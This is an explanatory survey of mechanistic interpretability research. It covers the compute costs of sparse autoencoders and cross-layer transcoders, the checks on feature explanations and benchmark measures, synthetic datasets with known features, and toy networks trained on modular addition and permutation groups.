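Training the autoencoder itself can take very little compute. In *Aligned Training* (2026), one run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on a single H100, for one layer of either Pythia 160M or Gemma 2 2B. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The same paper reports 352 hours for one layer of the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same training text and number of features per activation dimension, so training time doesn't depend only on model size.

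The compute for a single run also leaves out the search for good settings. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), most single-layer runs took about three H200-hours each, but all the runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 in total. These runs were for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, so their features describe a step of the computation rather than the activation at one point.

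To trace computations through the whole model, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later one. They then drew a graph of how the active features influence each other and the next token. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

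They also estimated the resources CLTs would require for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training CLTs, reports measured times for two smaller models.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3 million | 209 million | 41, measured | *CLT-Forge* |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 million | 307 million | 141, measured | *CLT-Forge* |
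| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210, estimated | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844, estimated | Ameisen and colleagues |

The estimates for Gemma closely follow a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × tokens × features × activation width × (1 + half the number of layers).

Each feature has one set of weights for reading and another for each layer it writes to, on average about half the layers. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Explaining the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute as explaining the 2B model because the 9B model has more layers and wider activations, and the estimate allows for more features and more text.

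By this formula, a 70-billion-parameter Llama would need about 16,000 H100-hours with the same 5 million features and 3 billion tokens as the 9B model, and about 260,000 with four times as many of each. These figures are probably too low, because the formula gives about 20 hours for the Llama-3.2-1B run, which took 141.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a way to avoid some of this computation. A straightforward CLT implementation connects every pair of layers, so its computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Because only a few features are active on any token, they used software that skips most of the inactive ones, and computation then grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1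 billion parameters. For models with up to 27 billion parameters, their multi-layer dictionaries cover four layers each.

The full Gemma Scope 2 release also includes sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. According to Google DeepMind's December 2025 announcement, *Gemma Scope 2*, the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

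The company's earlier release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), required about a fifth as much storage. It contained more than 400 autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the work used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of that used for Gemma 2 9B. That is roughly 35,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed above.

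Other researchers can reuse these dictionaries with little compute. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), training the transcoders, including debugging, took about 800 hours on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Anyone who downloads them can repeat the other experiments on a single workstation GPU. But a new model generally needs a new dictionary, so developers have to repeat the training with each generation.

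*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoder dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, but six of the sets come from models before chat training. Using one of those six to explain the chat version means assuming that its features still apply. McDougall and colleagues reduced this risk by further training the original model's dictionary on the chat model's replies. They cite earlier work in which most features carried over. That is encouraging for ordinary topics such as sport or grammar, but the original dictionary probably lacks any feature that appears only after preference training.

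### Which costs grow with the model

The table compares the resources each method needs on two Llama models of different sizes, using the same prompts and training text for both. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers with 32 heads each, and activations of 4,096 numbers. The larger has 70 billion parameters. The autoencoders and CLTs have 16 features per layer for each activation dimension, as in most of the Qwen dictionaries.

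| Task | Increase in cost from 8 to 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Storing activations from every layer | 5 times |
| One run of the model | 9 times |
| Gradient estimates for every head | 9 times |
| Training autoencoders for every layer | 10 times |
| Training a CLT without skipping inactive features | 24 times |
| Patching every head | 44 times |
| Patching every pair of heads in different layers | 220 times |

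This arithmetic understates what the dictionary methods require, since a larger model probably represents more concepts and its dictionary needs more training text. Goodfire estimates that tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models, but that a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions.

A dictionary can also have more weights than the model it describes. The *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 features at each of 36 layers. A full set has about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model. A CLT with 5 million features for the 70-billion-parameter Llama would have about 1.7 trillion weights, 24 times as many as the model.

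Better software, such as Goodfire's faster collection of activations and DeepMind's method for skipping inactive features, reduces the computing time for each step enough to make some methods practical on much bigger models. But the number of possible connections still grows just as quickly, so researchers who want to test every connection in a large model will still need gradient estimates.

### Checking the explanation

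A person who spent one minute on each of 30 million features would need about 250 working years, so developers leave most of the describing to language models. McDougall and colleagues showed a model passages where a feature was active and passages where it was not, and asked it to describe the feature. A model then had to use the description to pick out of a shuffled list the passages that activated the feature. This tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active, but not whether it predicts what the feature does to the output.

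Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when naming features from example passages. They discovered this by studying addition, where they could chart a feature's activity for every pair of numbers. One feature responded when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from the passages alone, they had thought it represented a sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features related to refusals, where nobody can list every case.

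Reading a graph takes further work. On a typical prompt, the researchers could remove about nine-tenths of a graph's features while losing about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. The reduced graph for a single word of output still often had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. To check a graph, they changed the activity of some features in the original model and measured whether others responded as the graph predicted, which they mostly did.

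They had good reason to run those tests, because a CLT can match a model's output while misrepresenting how the model produces it. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A CLT feature for A can write directly to the later layer where C appears, so the graph may connect A to C and leave out B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this error in a small logical network with known workings. Common training penalties make the error more likely because they favor using fewer active features. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. If these are confirmed, some of the money that a CLT saves on tracing has to be spent on extra tests of its graphs.

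Human investigators are scarce, and a person who has learned the answer to a test can't take it again. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate their 56 test models. They tried 13 sets of tools and ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tools, for a total of 11,648. The AI wrote about 25,000 tokens in each investigation, or roughly 290 million in all. Repeating the full test for every change to a tool was impractical, so they developed the tools with cheaper tests on 12 of the models. They also filtered the output of the sparse autoencoders in several stages, because the raw output was too long and noisy for the AI investigator to use.

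AI labour is cheaper than human labour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one complete AI investigation of a model's behaviour at about $1–2 in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, and a cheaper investigator model reduced that by more than 90%. The total cost still rises with the number of claims. One evaluation in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took 50,000 to 80,000 calls to an AI judge. Checking whether the judge is right is a less obvious expense, but an AI model can misread evidence just as a person can.

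### Access to the weights

Outsiders can't run white-box experiments on the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies keep the weights private. Ameisen and colleagues could trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic gave its own research team access to the model. Other groups can try the same method on an open model, but they can't repeat the Haiku experiments independently.

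Open weights solve only part of the problem. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3, released in 2026, came close to the leading closed models on many benchmarks, but its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, which is the memory of 70 H100s. Training data can also be private. The Qwen team trained its public autoencoders on in-house text, so others can use them but can't retrain them on the same data.

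An open model of up to about 30 billion parameters with a published dictionary is a practical choice for a group with a few GPUs. The group can then spend most of its budget on testing explanations, but it will need separate evidence before applying them to a larger or closed model.

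## Artificial data with known features

A dictionary of features for a chat model can take thousands of GPU-hours to train, and researchers have no list of the features the model actually uses to check it against. They can avoid both problems by generating artificial data. They choose a set of features, decide how often each one is active, and compute activations from them. They can then check whether a feature-finding method recovers those features, and a run can take minutes. These data are less realistic, since they contain no language and sometimes don't come from a network.

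### Five features in two dimensions

The best-known example began as a demonstration that superposition can happen. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then restore the list:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and each entry of WᵀW is the overlap (the dot product) between two directions. In the data, each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

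With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active on 5% of inputs, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero. A slightly negative bias b shrinks the two incorrect outputs of 0.31, and slightly longer directions offset its effect on the correct output.

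If features 1 and 3 are both active, the sum of their directions points along the direction of feature 2, with a length of 0.62. Ignoring b, the output is 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive, and only 0.19 for each active feature. Such errors are acceptable only if they are rare. Two or more features are active together on 2.3% of inputs when each is active 5% of the time, and on 81% when each is active 50% of the time. On dense data, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions, at right angles, and drops the rest. Without the ReLU, it does this no matter how sparse the data are.

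Training doesn't reliably produce the pentagon, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Even here, a researcher who knows the best solution has to check what a particular training run produced.

"Toy Models of Superposition" says that superposition probably occurs in real networks, as do neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Its claims about the pentagons and other shapes are much more tentative, because these might be peculiar to the toy model. In a toy network that computed absolute values, many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to a few others, a pattern other researchers had seen in language models. But Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated several of the experiments, found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions.

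If real networks store features as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be able to find them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first SAEs on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that later work extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. These findings fit the hypothesis, but they can't confirm that the SAEs found the right features.

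*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied a toy model with 1,000 features and 100 dimensions. It found that the network stored each feature either at nearly full length or hardly at all, and that it represented common features better than rare ones. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, point out that the 2022 experiments had unlimited training data, so they couldn't show what happens when a network overfits. At Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) still use toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* to study how superposition affects a network's weights. They consider this effect a central obstacle to extending circuit graphs from single prompts to a whole model.

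### Counting the features an SAE recovers

In the toy model, a network learned a direction for each feature. To test an SAE, researchers can choose the directions themselves, without a network. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test like this in 2022, with some success. Such tests usually had about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many.

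Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, each representing one feature. For each activation, they switched each feature on with a probability of 0.625%, which gives 20 active features on average. They then multiplied each active direction by a random strength near 1 and added the results. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) received only these sums. The researchers gave it the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. For each true direction, they found the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match.

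In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples to about 3 in a million. Korznikov and colleagues consider this closer to real models, where a few features are common and most are rare.

| SAE type | How it limits active features | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 strongest for each input | 99.9% | 43% |
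| BatchTopK | Keeps 20 per input on average across a batch | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, but the first part of the dictionary must also work alone | Almost none | 7–9% |

Explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy, did not reveal this. It is 1 minus the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The three SAE types that recovered almost nothing in the first version still explained about 67% of the variance, and all four types explained about 71% in the second.

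In the pentagon, for example, when features 1 and 3 are active, the direction of feature 2 alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, even though feature 2 is inactive. A large dictionary allows many more such coincidences. In 100 dimensions, a single random direction accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length on average, but the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12%. Twenty well-chosen directions can account for most of the squared length, even if none is a true feature.

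### Whether the task was solvable

Failing a test is weak evidence against a method if no method could have passed. Elhage and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. To recover k active features out of n, the number of dimensions has to grow in proportion to k × ln(n/k). In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, k is 20 and n is 3,200, so k × ln(n/k) is about 101, and the activations have 100 dimensions. The comparison is rough because the result doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. It also assumes that the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. Still, it suggests that the task is hard.

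TopK's 99.9% result shows that, with equal frequencies, the data contained enough information to identify the directions, so the other three SAEs failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

When features occur with unequal frequencies, the percentage recovered understates how useful the SAEs are for some purposes, because they recovered almost only the most common features. If they recovered exactly the most common ones, 7–9% of the features would account for 50–59% of all feature activity, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. That might be enough for someone who wants to describe what a model usually does. But Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features in order to show that a model has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception, and rare features matter a great deal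 for that purpose.

The artificial data also gave every feature a full-length direction, even those active 3 times in a million samples. A small trained network may not represent such rare features, as in the toy model with 1,000 features, and an SAE could not then find them.

Explained variance is still not a reliable measure of success, because three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance with the wrong features, however difficult the task was. The test is much weaker evidence about the share of features an SAE would recover from a language model.

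### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the same confusion occurs on real activations. They had no list of true features for these, so they compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had been prevented from learning properly.

A similar test was used earlier in image recognition, where saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly led a network to its answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change, because the random network has learned nothing. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed. They still outlined the objects in the picture, much as an edge detector would, and people had mistaken these outlines for insight into the network. The closest equivalent for SAEs is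 an experiment by Heap et al. (2025), cited by Korznikov et al., in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. An SAE has an encoder, which computes which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. They froze one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, they trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active per token.

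| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder, frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder, frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the activity of a single feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing SAE features can switch the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken in Paris. Descriptions written by a language model predicted where features would be active with 90% accuracy for the trained SAE and 88% for the SAE kept near its random initialization.

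The paper's summary that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. In the paper's significance tests, trained SAEs were reliably better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons can't establish equality, because each SAE had only three training runs.

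The most successful baseline is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other direction that it has learned, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such an SAE has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any given true feature, but it can come far closer than chance, and that may be enough to edit a fact.

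The causal editing score has a further weakness. On Llama 3 8B, a failed baseline SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit with no effect at all scores about 0.5. The frozen random decoder's 0.55 in the table therefore indicates almost no effect, while the trained SAE's 0.72 indicates a real one.

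The baselines do support the narrower conclusion that a good score on these measures doesn't show that an SAE has found a model's features. Korznikov and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and they describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. Anyone who trains a new type of SAE can run the same three baselines and report the gap between them and the SAE on each measure.

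### Adding correlation, hierarchy and scale

Independent features in random directions leave out much of what makes language difficult. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time. The compressed-sensing yardstick gives 34 × ln(16,384/34), or about 210 dimensions, which is well below 768, so this dataset has much more room than the 100-dimensional one. Its features also overlap less. A feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same 0.15 overlap in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

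The artificial data has two kinds of structure. First, some features tend to occur together. Each feature gets a random number from a bell curve, the numbers are correlated, and a feature is active when its number passes a threshold. The threshold is 1.96 for a feature that should be active 2.5% of the time. Second, 10,880 of the features belong to 128 family trees. A "golden retriever" feature can be active only if "dog" is active, and "dog" only if "animal" is. Siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together. As in language, a few features are common and most are rare.

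The SAEs had room for only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models are probably always smaller than the number of features in the model. Training one takes 15–20 minutes on an H100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types. Several findings from real language models reappeared:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.
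- Allowing more features to be active made an SAE miss fewer occurrences of a feature but raise more false alarms.
- Ordinary supervised classifiers detected features better than SAEs did.

This last comparison used the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE reached about 0.88, and the classifiers averaged 0.974. The classifiers' result is also a check on whether the task is solvable. They had labels to learn from and the SAEs didn't, but their high score shows that information about the 4,096 most common features is present in the activations and easy to read.

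Agreement with known findings is encouraging, but it could depend on the particular settings chosen. Nobody knows how much correlation or what tree depth would match a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied these and other settings, and the overall pattern held.

The ranking of SAE types on SynthSAEBench is less stable when experimenters train the SAEs differently, and the same would be true on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAE types on the dataset, with the settings from their earlier test. TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who didn't include TopK, ranked Matryoshka first. The two groups also used somewhat different formulas for recovery.

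Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but learned poor features, which would have been hard to discover without knowing the true features. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its features one at a time. It takes the dictionary direction that accounts for the largest part of the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats the step on what remains. This procedure is more flexible than the single calculation in an ordinary SAE. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increases overlap, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance even though its recovery of true features fell, while every other type of SAE explained less.

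On the pentagon, with features 1 and 3 active, this procedure would select feature 2 and subtract it, leaving no remainder. Such shortcuts become more numerous as the directions overlap more. On a language model, an experimenter would see only the improved reconstruction and could easily mistake it for progress.

### Testing the measures themselves

SynthSAEBench can also show whether a measure of SAE quality gives high scores to good SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs on language models. He trained 35 SAEs, of five types and seven levels of sparsity, on the artificial data and built versions of the SAEBench tasks from the known features. As controls, he added three deliberately damaged SAEs (two with random weights and one with a shuffled dictionary) and a perfect oracle. The oracle's dictionary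 consists of the 4,096 most common true directions and its activations are always correct, so a sound measure should rank it first.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) failed this control. To measure SCR, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, then switch off the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting, which switches off 10 features, the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

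Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. Researchers switch off the features that matter most to one classifier and measure how much more its accuracy drops than that of the others. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of SAEs agreed with a ranking by how well they actually recovered the directions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

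| Measure | Few features used | Many features used |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

With 500 features switched off, better SAEs got lower SCR scores, possibly because a good SAE has one feature for each concept, so switching off 500 removes many concepts besides gender. TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 features were unrelated to recovery.

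Chanin also found support for these verdicts in a real language model, by measuring SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at intervals during training. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

Sparse probing held up best, especially a newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5, but its scores can saturate. On the artificial data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 features, although their true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is also too noisy to detect small differences. When Chanin repeated the original one-feature version on a single unchanged SAE, the scores varied so much that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least about 0.035. The gap between the trained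 SAE and the frozen random decoder on this measure was 0.03. Averaging over three runs, as Korznikov and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but part of the apparent match may still come from the measure's imprecision.

Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin trained four variants of one Matryoshka design on Gemma, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs.

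Artificial data can't validate every measure. Automatic descriptions require real text, and causal editing requires a language model that produces factual statements. Chanin could check how noisy these two measures were and how they behaved during training, but couldn't check them against true features.

### If features are not sparse directions

Everything so far assumes that a model's features are directions and that only a few are active at once. These assumptions may be false for some concepts. For instance, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE could cover the circle with many separate directions, and it would be unclear how many to count as correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some features are not single directions. They also cite proposals that concepts occupy curved surfaces or many-sided regions of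 activation space.

They reply that their dataset is a best case. SAEs are designed to find sparse directions, so an SAE that fails on data built from sparse directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the failures of SAEs on the assumption that features are sparse directions. But an SAE that recovers every artificial feature may still fail on a model that represents concepts in another way.

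In these datasets, though, the experimenters choose the feature directions at random or push them all apart equally, and a trained network can arrange them better. Elhage and colleagues observed that their toy networks often placed features that occur together at right angles to each other, where they don't interfere, and let features overlap if they rarely occur together. Data arranged that way might be easier for an SAE than random data, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they say that a more realistic setting would only make the task harder. Researchers could test this by letting a toy network arrange thousands of correlated features and training SAEs on its activations.

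Real activations also have properties that nobody thought to include in artificial data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on different models and counted dead features, which never become active. Almost none were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The difference came from a constant offset in the activations. In some models, a few dimensions have large values on every input, so a feature pointing away from the offset never becomes active and one pointing along it is always active.

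To isolate the cause, Simon and colleagues generated artificial activations in which they controlled γ, the size of the average activation divided by the size of its variation. With 100,000 samples, their formula for the share of features that can never rise above zero at the start of training is

Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below z. At γ = 1 the share is about 1 in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and competition between features in a TopK SAE kills many more. In both versions of the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, γ is below 0.2, so that test could never have revealed the problem.

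The artificial activations followed the formula closely. Simon and colleagues then measured γ in 454 layers of real language, vision, protein and genomic models. γ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for the two ways a feature can die. On AlphaFold3, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

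## Small networks trained on arithmetic and games

Researchers can study a learned computation by training a small network on a simple task, such as arithmetic or a board game. Artificial activations have known features, but no network has learned to compute anything with them. A small trained network learns its own solution, as a language model does, and the rules of these tasks are understood well enough that researchers have a fair chance of recognising it. But nobody knows the solution in advance, and careful teams have sometimes interpreted the same kind of network differently.

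### Addition around a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got those right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

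According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb).

The network then scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

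The sum 5 + 4, which is 2 with a modulus of 7, shows why one frequency isn't enough. Each step is a seventh of a turn at frequency 1 and two sevenths at frequency 2.

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 at frequency 1, almost the same as the correct answer's score of 1. The trained network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

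Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. They then found that the matrix that turns neuron activations into answer scores can be approximated almost exactly with ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple function of a single frequency.

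Removing parts of the computation provided another test of the explanation. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's loss, so the rest had been noise that slightly hurt performance. Removing the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The researchers also used the explanation to find changes during training that accuracy alone had hidden. They tested earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies, and then without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.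 Nanda and colleagues cautioned that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to this task.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some transformers trained on modular addition use a "pizza" method instead of the "clock" method. The clock method adds the two numbers' angles to get another point on the circle. The pizza method adds the points themselves as vectors. For inputs a and b at frequency w, the sum points halfway between the two original vectors and has length 2 · |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. If the two points are almost opposite each other, the vectors nearly cancel and that frequency provides little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

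Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock model and a pizza model from the earlier study and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both models, the inputs to these neurons formed a disc, with two directions explaining over 99% of the variance. Both models responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to distinguish pizza models from clock models. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network share one algorithm and that the clock form doesn't arise naturally.

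*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single account of how networks do modular addition. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 15, for example, the candidates are about four apart. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

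The dispute isn't quite over, because the answer depends on where in the network one looks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined the final scores of networks trained with a modulus of 31. On a measure where Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza, these networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990. A network could add arrows at its first layer and still produce clock-like scores at its last, so both findings may be right. Goodness of fit can mislead here, because the same paper found that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and vice versa.

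Modular addition is a good test of whether a method can find the frequencies a network uses, because nobody disputes what they are. It is a poorer test of whether a method describes each neuron correctly, since experts have changed their description of the neurons.

### Two readings of the permutation networks

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 reorderings of five objects are another. Doing two reorderings in a row always has the same effect as a single reordering. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to predict that single reordering from the two, and proposed a generalisation of the circular method.

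In this account, the network stores each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes c and taking the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Two families of such matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest lowered the test loss by 70%.

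Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. Apart from a simple odd-or-even property, they found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Instead, neurons sorted reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on a to one that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's coset. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering.

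Stander and colleagues tested the idea that the useful information in a neuron's sum is whether it is zero. If so, the ReLU loses information by turning negative sums into zeros, and replacing it with the absolute value, which keeps negative sums distinct from zero, should reduce the loss. When they made this change in trained networks, the loss fell and accuracy stayed perfect, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

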